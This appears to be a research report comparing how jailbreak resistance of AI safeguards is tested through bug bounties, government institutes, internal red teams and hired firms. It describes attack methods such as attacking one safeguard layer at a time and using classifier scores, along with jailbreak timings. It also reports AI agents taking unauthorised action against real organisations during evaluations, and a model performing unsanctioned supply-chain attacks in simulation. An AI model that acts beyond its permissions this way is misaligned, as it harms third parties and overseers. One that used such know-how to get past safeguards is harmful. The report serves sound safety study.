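| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | One, at half detail |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail; no figure for half detail |
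| Final version with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None, even at half detail |

By Anthropic's own pass mark, attackers found four universal jailbreaks in the first system and one in the second. Few people seem to have noticed, because the paper's summary and Anthropic's post about it both concentrate on the final system, where attackers found none. The four in the first system took an average of 27 hours each to develop, according to the people who found them, and the one in the second took 100 hours. Anthropic deployed both systems, unlike the laboratory prototype in the first bounty, and measured how often they refused requests in the first week.

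Between the second system and the third, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced half the questions, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. It wanted participants to work on the most dangerous kind of attack. But an attack that answers six of the eight questions counts as a high-risk find, and participants now had less reason to report one. The lower pay could therefore partly explain a lower count of high-risk finds, although the third system's rate per attempt was almost identical to the second's.

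Anthropic now runs a continuing programme through HackerOne, limited to biological threats, with applications open all year. Besides finding jailbreaks, the company wants to learn whether its monitoring detects the attacks and to provide a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks already circulating. Anthropic promises to pay on a sliding scale for detailed and accurate answers, but it alone decides what qualifies.

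### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has announced a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology since July 2025. The first covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. The second, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), came less than two months later.

| Announced | Product | Questions | Top reward | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten | $25,000 | $10,000 for clearing all ten with several prompts |
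| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten | $25,000 | Same second prize; the attack must not trigger moderation |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in Codex Desktop only | Five | $25,000 | No second prize; the attack must not trigger moderation |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A predefined challenge, number not stated | $50,000 | Continuing private programme |

In all four, participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI kept the option of smaller awards for partial wins.

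The $10,000 second prize in the 2025 programmes was sensible because it gave attackers who needed two or three prompts, and so failed the main test, a reason to come forward. By April 2026 OpenAI had dropped it from the published terms, so these attackers could only hope for a discretionary award. The 2026 programme also halved the number of questions, which made the test less strict.

A search for universal jailbreaks confined to Codex Desktop, the desktop application for OpenAI's coding agent, gives limited evidence about GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, where the safeguards around the model may differ.

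OpenAI appears to have published no results from any of these bounties, and its announcements contain no figures for participants, hours or submissions. When it doubled the reward in July 2026, it did not mention whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. It may have wanted to attract better attackers because nobody had won, or to see what else could be found because somebody had. Outsiders cannot tell, and it would be a mistake to treat the silence as a null result, which would show that a search of roughly known size took place and failed. Anthropic, by contrast, published enough detail for outsiders to dispute its grading and thresholds.

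### Gray Swan's open competitions

Gray Swan's competitions instead test AI agents, models that use tools such as email, databases and web browsers to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open competition that the company held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Participants tried to make agents break their instructions in 44 simulated situations, for example by getting a medical assistant to open another patient's records. The organisers hid the names of the 22 models behind the agents and added new targets each week. An AI system judged each entry first, and participants could appeal to human experts from UK AISI and its American counterpart.

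Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly, on every type of forbidden behaviour.

These results look far worse than those of Anthropic's bounty partly because an attack counted as a success if it worked once in a single situation. Most of the successful attacks were closely tailored to one behaviour and one model, so they were nearer to task-specific jailbreaks than to universal ones. Some did carry over, including a reusable template that caused violations in 58% of the behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Even 58% would fall short of the three-quarters that FAR.AI requires before it calls an attack universal. More worrying for developers, attacks that beat the most robust models tended to work on the weaker ones as well, so a participant who breaks a hard target may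 be able to break several easier ones with no extra work.

A competition's success rate depends heavily on what the organisers divide by. The 62,000 successes are about 3.4% of all attempts, but the competition paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7% because its denominator is user sessions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports two success rates for a later Gray Swan competition with 464 participants and 13 models. Participants could try an attack in several chats before submitting it. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is about 3% of the 271,588 chats and 13% of the 67,634 submissions.

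The later competition dealt only with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that an agent will read while doing its job. Gray Swan has repeated this format several times since late 2025. On 20 October 2026 it relaunched its competition site, the Arena, with another indirect prompt injection challenge offering $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the challenge the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. Reflection is a sponsor and so not a neutral judge, but the prize fund is larger than the $171,800 of the spring 2025 competition.

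Gray Swan's public Arena offers only models with their safeguards on. The company also runs private arenas for developers, sometimes with models that have no safeguards, where participants are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements. One company can therefore run both open and closed searches for jailbreaks in the same developer's models, and the public hears mainly about the open ones.

### What the rewards pay for

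Anthropic's open challenge paid $55,000 for roughly 3,700 hours of work, or about $15 an hour. The first bounty paid $95,000 for a central estimate of 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour, with a range of $13 to $29 depending on the estimate of hours. These are low rates for skilled security work, and the averages overstate what most participants earned. In the open challenge, four winning entries took all the money and the other participants received nothing.

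A participant deciding whether to enter has to guess the time needed and the chance of winning. Suppose someone expects to spend 200 hours on an OpenAI bounty and sees a one-in-ten chance of success. A $25,000 prize is then worth $2,500 on average, or $12.50 an hour, and doubling the prize raises this to $25. Someone with well-paid work available might still decline. If better safeguards also halve the chance of success, doubling the prize only keeps the expected pay at $12.50 an hour.

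Offering a prize only to the first finder makes taking part less worthwhile, because a participant can succeed and still lose to someone faster. It favours people who can start immediately and work full time. It also gives the developer less information, since a second person with a different method has little financial reason to finish it. Anthropic's continuing programme avoids some of these problems by paying for each new universal jailbreak. OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 terms reserved the main prize for the first success, although its July 2026 announcement no longer mentions being first.

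Paying for partial success keeps more people involved and brings in near misses, which are useful warnings, but participants may settle for easy points. The first bounty paid on a sliding scale, and many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the grading, so Anthropic's later shift of money towards universal jailbreaks looks reasonable. Gray Swan spreads its prizes more widely. Its spring 2025 competition had several leaderboards and rewarded the total number of successes, speed and the first break of each target. The total prize fund came to less than ten cents per attempt.

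Many participants are not doing this mainly for the money. Anthropic's open challenge started without a prize, and it drew more participants in one week than the paid bounty had active participants in two months. Recognition is part of the attraction. Anthropic published the winners' names, and a leaderboard gives a talented amateur something to show an employer. Gray Swan now offers training certificates and invites its best performers to do paid testing.

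Non-disclosure agreements remove much of this reward. An academic who needs publications, or a hobbyist with a large online following, may benefit more from finding a jailbreak outside the programme and posting it publicly than from the bounty. The secrecy has a good safety reason, but it probably drives away some of the people most likely to find a jailbreak, and the developer then tends to learn of their results at the same time as everyone else.

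Bounties for ordinary software flaws compete with jailbreak bounties for talent. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI would pay up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings in its security programme, more than three times its reward for a universal biology jailbreak. Many good jailbreakers could not easily switch, because the skills differ. But attacks on agents increasingly require conventional security expertise, and people who have it can choose the programme that pays better.

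### Many attackers, with little access

The best argument for opening a search to outsiders is that nobody knows in advance who will be good at it. The top performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a developer recruiting security engineers would probably never have interviewed. In HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Dane Sherrets, an architect at the company, argues that finding flaws takes a different mindset from building models, and that internal teams need outsiders for continuous testing under real conditions. HackerOne sells this service, but the open challenge supports his argument to some extent, since outsiders took no more than a week to break a system that had done well in Anthropic's automated tests.

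The pool of such people may be getting smaller, however. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first Arena competition, in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot. As a result, Fredrikson said, fewer people are both able and willing to do the work. The Arena's online community has held steady at about 15,000, but only because the company has worked hard to keep people interested. Fredrikson's solution is training. He thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new Arena has beginners' challenges that stay open between competitions. These may well keep up the number of participants, but it is much less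 certain that they will produce people who can find a universal jailbreak in a well-guarded model.

Open entry also brings in poor reports that somebody has to read. A quarter of the reports in Anthropic's first bounty never reached analysis, even though the company had selected the participants. AI tools have made the problem worse in ordinary software security. In July 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Gray Swan requires a human to direct any AI agent that takes part and bans people who let one run unattended.

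Jailbreaking is in some ways easier in a bounty program than in real life. Participants in the open challenge got feedback from a grader, and Anthropic did not investigate people who kept setting off the classifiers. But outsiders generally can't see how close an attack came to getting past a classifier, and most lack the resources to spend months on the problem or build their own software for it.

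The results for Anthropic's two-stage system suggest that this matters. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, while bounty participants' 569,000 attempts produced none that yielded full detail. Cunningham and colleagues do not name these experts, but they thank UK AISI, US CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the safeguards.

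## Government testing bodies

The specialists at UK AISI and US CAISI have repeatedly found universal jailbreaks, and UK AISI has sometimes needed less than a working day.

### Voluntary agreements and repeated rounds

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In April 2024, according to UK AISI's log of its work, it agreed with its American counterpart, since renamed US CAISI, to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year the two bodies had examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. UK AISI has since made agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The Microsoft agreement, from May 2026, covers safeguard testing.

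UK AISI said in October 2024 that it had spent its first year concentrating on systems likely to match or beat the best existing models. It also argued that state-backed testers have unusual expertise in national security risks and can build it into their tests. That expertise matters for jailbreaks because somebody has to judge whether an answer would really help an attacker.

Developers take part voluntarily. Anthropic's work with the two bodies began with consultations and grew into a continuing partnership in which the testers see systems at several stages of development. In each round, the developer hands over a version of its safeguards, the testers attack it and report what succeeded, and the developer revises it for the next round. Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily during critical phases. The testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards both before and after deployment.

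One round of testing can expose a vulnerability, but the developer needs another to learn whether the fix stops both the reported jailbreak and similar ones. Testers also learn more about the system each round, which makes later rounds a tougher test but makes the time they take harder to interpret. A jailbreak that takes five hours in the fourth round draws on what the testers learned in the first three.

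### How access shortens a search

In September 2025 Anthropic listed four kinds of access that it gave both bodies. Each saves the testers some work that an outside attacker would have to do.

The government testers received prototypes of the safeguards before launch. An outsider can start only once the product is available, when rebuilding it is expensive. Testers with a prototype can report design flaws while they are still easy to fix, and can apply what they learn to each later version.

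The testers also received the same model in several configurations, from completely unprotected to fully guarded, so they could work on one layer at a time. Suppose an attack has to defeat two layers, and one idea in a hundred works against each. A tester who can attack only the whole system, and sees only whether the whole attempt succeeded, would need about 10,000 combinations on average, compared with about 200 ideas for one who can test the layers separately. The real reduction is smaller because layers interact, and a trick that defeats one may fail against the other. The unprotected version also gives the testers a standard for grading answers, as it does in Anthropic's bounties.

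The documents Anthropic shared covered the design of the safeguards, known vulnerabilities, internal reports on the safeguards, and its detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. Bounty participants get some of this, such as the target questions. Without the rest, they can spend days rediscovering a weakness the developer already knows about.

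Finally, the testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. An ordinary user learns only that the system blocked a request, but a tester with the scores can see how close the request came to getting through, and so can tell whether a change helped even when the attempt fails.

OpenAI has given UK AISI similar access. For GPT-5.6, its testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that screens conversations, the exact wording of the policies the monitor applies, and live labels from the classifiers. OpenAI calls this grey-box access, meaning testers can see part of the system's inner workings. It gave the private firms testing GPT-5.6 much the same access, so this alone no longer sets government testers apart.

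Anthropic does not estimate how much time each kind of access saves, so it is hard to say how much longer an equally skilled outsider would need. Outsiders can also make up for poor access with patience, and many of them can search at once.

### Universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's classifiers

The two bodies attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found several universal jailbreaks, one of which exposed a weakness in the basic design. Anthropic decided to restructure the safeguards to address the whole class of attacks instead of blocking only that method. The September 2025 post doesn't identify the new design, which may be the single classifier that the company described four months later.

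The post also omits most of what a reader would need to compare these finds with the bounty results, including the number of universal jailbreaks, the hours spent, and scores on a fixed set of questions. Some of the versions that failed may have been prototypes that no customer used. Anthropic credits most of the finds to government testers in general, so readers can't tell what US CAISI found on its own.

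Even so, "several" is a lot compared with the bounty results. Bounty participants made 226,000 attempts on one of the systems guarding Opus 4 and cleared all eight target questions only once, at half detail. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that skill and access matter more than the number of attempts. Anthropic sees the two kinds of search as complementary because bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide pool of people, while specialist teams can find subtle weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to spot.

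In February 2026 UK AISI reported that software it had built to improve attacks automatically had produced universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems, including classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human effort. A system's long record of withstanding human attacks is therefore weaker evidence of its security than it used to be, because software can keep searching at a scale no group of people could match. But experts had to build the method, so the result doesn't show that an amateur could do the same.

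### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 leading AI systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Answers that accurate exceed the half-detail pass mark in Anthropic's bounties. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so it predates Claude Fable 5, for which UK AISI had only a partial jailbreak at launch.

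The best-known figure in the report compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. Finding it took an expert about ten minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

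The increase is real progress, but the ratio needs some care. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so the figure covers only the time needed to look it up and apply it. For the later system, the testers had to invent something new. If nobody had published the earlier weakness, the first figure would have been higher and the ratio lower. The comparison also rests on just two systems, and differences between developers may account for part of the gap. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at UK AISI, reported that some of the latest models from different companies took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, a tenfold difference even without a six-month gap between them.

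The gap between subjects is even wider. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for the biological requests that the safeguards were built to stop, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Developers have put most of their effort into biology, and a classifier designed for one subject doesn't protect another. UK AISI adds that a subject with fewer harmless uses is easier to defend without obstructing ordinary users. Protection also varies within a single subject, and the institute found that some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

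This helps explain why public reports about the same model conflict. Someone can post a model's offensive output on launch day while the developer correctly reports that its biology safeguards are strong. Davies says this makes the subject hard to follow from outside.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. Users can easily remove the trained refusals and leave out the classifiers, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. UK AISI's attacks on these models took about as little time as its attacks on the least-defended closed systems.

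UK AISI found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a science test, with how well they resisted a set of attacks from Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition. More capable models were slightly more robust on the whole, but differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). If the comparison included all 22 models in the competition, chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about one time in six. GPQA is also an imperfect measure of capability, as Davies acknowledges, and attacks on agents may not behave like jailbreaks for biology questions. Still, the data give developers no reason to count on the next model being safer just because it is more capable. UK AISI attributes the gains so far mainly to deliberate work on safeguards, and warns that a more capable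 model can even become easier to attack if the monitor watching it falls behind.

Expert hours have other weaknesses as a measure. Davies calls them "pretty rough" and says his team is working on something better. The hours cover the work on one attack but leave out the years of practice behind it. UK AISI also cautions that the compliance rates behind its comparison don't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

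UK AISI argues that safeguards are useful even if testers can break every system, because they give governments and companies time to prepare. Dangerous capabilities appear first in a few expensive models and become cheaper to reproduce later, so strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the point at which misuse becomes easy. On this view, a safeguard that takes seven hours to break is much better than one that takes ten minutes. Davies still thinks developers are a long way from stopping determined attackers, who improve their methods as the defences improve.

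### OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2

The trends report does not name the models it compares. OpenAI's system cards are more specific about what UK AISI found, particularly on cyber misuse.

| Model | What UK AISI tested | Result | State of the fixes at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber safeguards | A universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work | OpenAI changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check the final version |
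| GPT-5.6 | Cyber safeguards, over several rounds | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported ones; UK AISI expected to find similar ones |
| GPT-6 Astra | Behaviour, with cyber classifiers off | No government jailbreak result in the card's section on jailbreak testing | Not applicable |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyber capability, with safeguards off | A capability result, not a jailbreak | Not applicable |

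OpenAI reports that UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in longer tasks where the model acts over many steps. Getting answers to every question is also the main requirement of OpenAI's biology bounty, but OpenAI doesn't say in the system card whether the jailbreak met the bounty's other conditions, such as using a single prompt.

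OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not verify that the final setup worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway. It reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its separate campaigns with outside red-teamers. That is useful evidence about those jailbreaks, but it doesn't replace the check UK AISI was unable to complete.

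OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, including some that let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The GPT-5.6 results were worse in one respect, since many jailbreaks make a model less useful but these appeared not to lower its scores on public hacking benchmarks. An attacker using one would therefore have had close to the model's full capabilities.

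Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak UK AISI had reported. To its credit, OpenAI also disclosed in the card that the institute expected more red-teaming to turn up similar ones. In the testers' view, then, fixing the known jailbreaks had not fixed the underlying weakness. In the same card, OpenAI reports that it mitigated all the findings of four private testing firms before launch, which on its own would give a much better impression of the safeguards.

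The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 is for cyber, which is harder to defend than biology, the subject of the seven-hour figure in the trends report. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that safeguards had stopped improving. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6's monitoring also suggest that cyber is harder to defend. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitors caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones, although the two sets of examples may not have been equally hard. The phrase "often within hours" isn't enough to compare GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 fairly, because the testers knew OpenAI's systems better by the time they tested GPT-5.6, and the card doesn't give the number of rounds or the time each one took.

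There is less evidence on the GPT-6 models. The jailbreak testing section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's own searches, a check by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and tests by four private firms, which found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. It includes no government results. OpenAI does list UK AISI as an outside evaluator of the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intended) and of how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

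The institute had the model before its release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would attack targets it had no permission to touch. The testers switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it, so the test didn't measure how hard those classifiers are to get past. UK AISI may also have looked for jailbreaks in Astra's safeguards, but the card's section on jailbreaks doesn't report any findings from the institute. This is a significant gap because, with GPT-5.6, it was government testers who predicted further jailbreaks.

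OpenAI gave two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same set of safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, so UK AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 are the closest thing in OpenAI's cards to government evidence on these two models. The newer models themselves are more resistant. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But UK AISI's testers devise new attacks, and results on a fixed set of old prompts don't measure how the model would do against those.

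The GPT-6.2 models followed in November 2026. OpenAI observed that their resistance to jailbreaks had slipped and adjusted what they refuse in high-risk areas, according to passages quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest simulated company network with safeguards disabled. The institute stresses that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards active. They do show how much a jailbreak could unlock if it left the model's abilities intact, as the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks appeared to.

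The jailbreak-testing sections of the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards attribute no findings to US CAISI, though it may have tested these models and reported privately. It did most of its publicly documented jailbreak work alongside UK AISI on Anthropic's classifiers.

### Time, staff and control over the results

Developers keep changing their safeguards until launch, so testers have the least time with the version the public will use. The testers who had just broken an earlier configuration of GPT-5.5 could not check the final one because of a fault in one test version. Private firms had more than a month with GPT-5.6, but OpenAI doesn't state how long UK AISI had.

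UK AISI is also small for the range of its work. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and has grown since, but it studies biology, chemistry, hacking, loss of control and the social effects of AI as well as safeguards. It has tested more than 30 systems in two years, or more than one a month, so it can't give each of them the months it spent on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. A system tested for only a few days may look stronger than it is.

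Developers decide what the testers can see and publish many of the results themselves. In its own publications, UK AISI withholds details that could help attackers, and its trends report explicitly avoids comparing particular models or companies. This is reasonable, because a public ranking would show criminals which models are easiest to attack, and companies might stop cooperating. But it also means customers can't find out whether the product they use is the one that took ten minutes to jailbreak or the one that took seven hours.

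In summer 2026, some AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during UK AISI evaluations. The institute was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. According to its incident report, it had deliberately given the models internet access and, as a trusted partner of the developers, had switched off the models' cyber classifiers. Its security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped the evaluations and isolated the affected systems within about an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. UK AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

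These tests measured capability and involved no safeguards to break. But the incident disrupted the institute's most dangerous cyber work, and on 1 October the institute had still not finished the security improvements it described. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. In its published test of that model's unauthorised attacks, UK AISI simulated every action, which removed the risk to real systems.

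A developer can also decline to submit a model. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to UK AISI. Only American organisations had vetted it. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

Anthropic said in its launch post that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. This may explain why a British body didn't have the model, but it doesn't directly explain why the test was skipped. The White House's request that month for American officials to test new models before UK AISI did may also have played a part. If so, it didn't have the same effect on OpenAI, because UK AISI tested Astra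 before its release in the same week. The Cabinet Office responded only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

The missed test may have mattered less for jailbreaks than the headlines suggested, because Mythos models have fewer safeguards to defeat than the public Fable versions. UK AISI mainly lost the chance to measure the model's abilities before others began using it. But a voluntary agreement would not have stopped Anthropic from also releasing a model to the general public without a test.

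## Internal red teams and independent testers

A developer's own red team already has access to the developer's models, so it can start months before launch, attack any version and continue after release. Independent testers usually see much less of the system. They are freer to report unfavorable results, although the developer pays some of them.

### What an internal team can do

Government testers see classifier scores and unguarded models when a developer chooses to share them. An internal team can have permanent access to both, and can also read the examples the classifiers were trained on and look for kinds of harmful request that those examples miss. While testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's red-teamers could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which customers can't see. Testers can learn from it why an attack failed, and OpenAI acknowledges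 that this access makes jailbreaks easier to find than they would be from outside.

One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a single Nvidia A100 chip for almost 23 years. The estimate covers the computation Astra used while under attack, but not the computation used by the attacking models. GPU-hours can't sensibly be compared with the hours people spend on a bounty. OpenAI notes that its newer attacking models achieve more with the same computation, so its GPU-hours aren't comparable from one year to the next either.

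An internal team can test a fix on the day a colleague writes it. Outside testers have to wait for the developer to send them a new version, which may not work properly, as UK AISI found with GPT-5.5. Internal teams can also keep old jailbreaks and rerun them all against each new model, which engineers call regression testing. OpenAI did this for Astra and found no material weakening of its defenses.

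The attacks then become training material. OpenAI trains its models to resist attacks generated by its automated attacker, GPT-Red. A model trained against one attacker will do well when the same attacker tests it, so OpenAI kept another attacker out of training and had it write half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests. Astra also did better than earlier models against a separate group of attackers that adapt over several turns and had not contributed to its training. This is decent evidence that the model's resistance extends beyond GPT-Red's attacks, although the adaptive attackers also came from inside OpenAI.

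### Why a low success rate can hide a universal jailbreak

In January 2025, Anthropic ran an automated test of 10,000 synthetic prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the company's first classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The result doesn't show whether a universal jailbreak existed.

A rate of 4.4% means that about 440 of the 10,000 prompts worked. Suppose the prompts had come from 100 methods, each tried on 100 questions. If every method worked on four or five questions, none would be a universal jailbreak. But the rate would be the same if four methods worked on every question and a fifth worked on 40. An attacker who found one of those four would stop trying other methods and use it for every question.

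A fixed set of prompts can't adapt to the defence either, as the people in Anthropic's open challenge did the following month.

The same problem affects tests of newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Fable 5 and an older Claude model, Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three AI judges rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but the study concluded that the remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall figures suggest.

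OpenAI now reports a stricter measure than the average pass rate for tests with adaptive attackers. The attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all of them. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the model's average pass rate is 99%, but its chance of passing all of 100 attempts is only 37%. This measure is much closer to an attacker's real situation, but it doesn't test whether the attack that finally worked would also work on the next request.

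*Risk Under Pressure* points out that a success rate at a fixed number of queries also ignores how much computation each attack needs, which can differ by orders of magnitude. The paper proposes plotting risk against computation instead, so that readers can judge whether an attack would be worth the computation to an attacker.

### Internal tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic and OpenAI released new models two days apart in September 2026. Their system cards describe internal tests that are much more realistic than the January 2025 test.

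Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a revised version of the 400-turn automated test the company used on Fable 5. A model without refusal training plays a human red-teamer trying to get hacking help. Each task has a goal that software can check, such as encrypting a victim's files in a simulated ransomware attack, so nobody has to judge whether an answer only looks dangerous, which was a persistent difficulty in the biology bounties.

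Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. The company had dropped two tasks from the test, added seven and switched to a newer model to catch attackers that cheat. It reran three older models on the new version, eight times each, so the comparison between them is fair. The results can't be compared with figures from earlier cards. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours its own staff spent attacking the model.

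The company's conclusion about Fable 5.1 also rules out less than its earlier one about Fable 5. When it launched Fable 5, it stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, it states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the top level of its severity scale and is meant for techniques that are both universal and easy to obtain, so a universal jailbreak that took a specialist months to find would not qualify.

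Testing one layer at a time can reveal changes that don't show up in a whole-system result. Without its additional safeguards or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. These were ordinary requests, not jailbreaks, and many of the failures concerned illegal drugs, but even a small drop in the model's own refusals leaves more for the classifiers to catch.

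OpenAI tested Astra with and without its safeguards. With them in place, known cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks. A search for new methods found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures, which it continues to test, but doesn't report how many jailbreaks were found or whether any was universal. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make them slow and laborious to find.

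### Conflicts of interest

These results come from companies that wanted to release the models and also chose the tests. Both companies largely compared the new model with their own previous one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as the usual practice among AI labs and criticises it for showing whether a model has improved, but not whether it is secure or how it compares with a competitor's.

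Internal testers may also share the assumptions of the people who designed the safeguards. If both groups expect a harmful request to look harmful, the testers will mostly write requests that do. Anthropic's experience suggests this is a real problem. Government testers found most of the universal jailbreaks that led the company to restructure its classifiers, although Anthropic's own staff must have known the system better.

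Launch dates put pressure on internal red teams, because a team that finds a serious problem a week before release has to ask its own colleagues to delay the product. This pressure can affect the published result even if nobody hides anything, since many findings are borderline and somebody has to decide which of them count.

These objections to internal red teams have good answers. Almost no outsiders have as much access, and none can fix a weakness as quickly as the people who built the system. Developers also have the most to lose from a public failure. After the jailbreak reports of June 2026, Anthropic had to suspend access to Fable 5, its newest public model, which must have given it a strong incentive to find the next jailbreak first. And OpenAI did publish that its own team had broken Astra's safeguards, even though four outside firms had reported nothing that met the company's criteria.

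However, the incentive is weaker for failures that stay private. If a criminal finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret, the developer may never know. Internal testing is probably the best way to find and fix jailbreaks, but it does little to convince outsiders that few remain.

### Hired testers

Developers bring in outside organisations partly to answer these objections. Those that attacked the two September models mostly reported success for the safeguards.

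| Tester | Model | Stated effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Claude Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak; 11 candidate breaks |
| 10a Labs | Claude Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Claude Fable 5.1 | Automated attacker, 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploits; useful answers to two questions, neither in the clearly harmful half |
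| Four unnamed private firms | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse |

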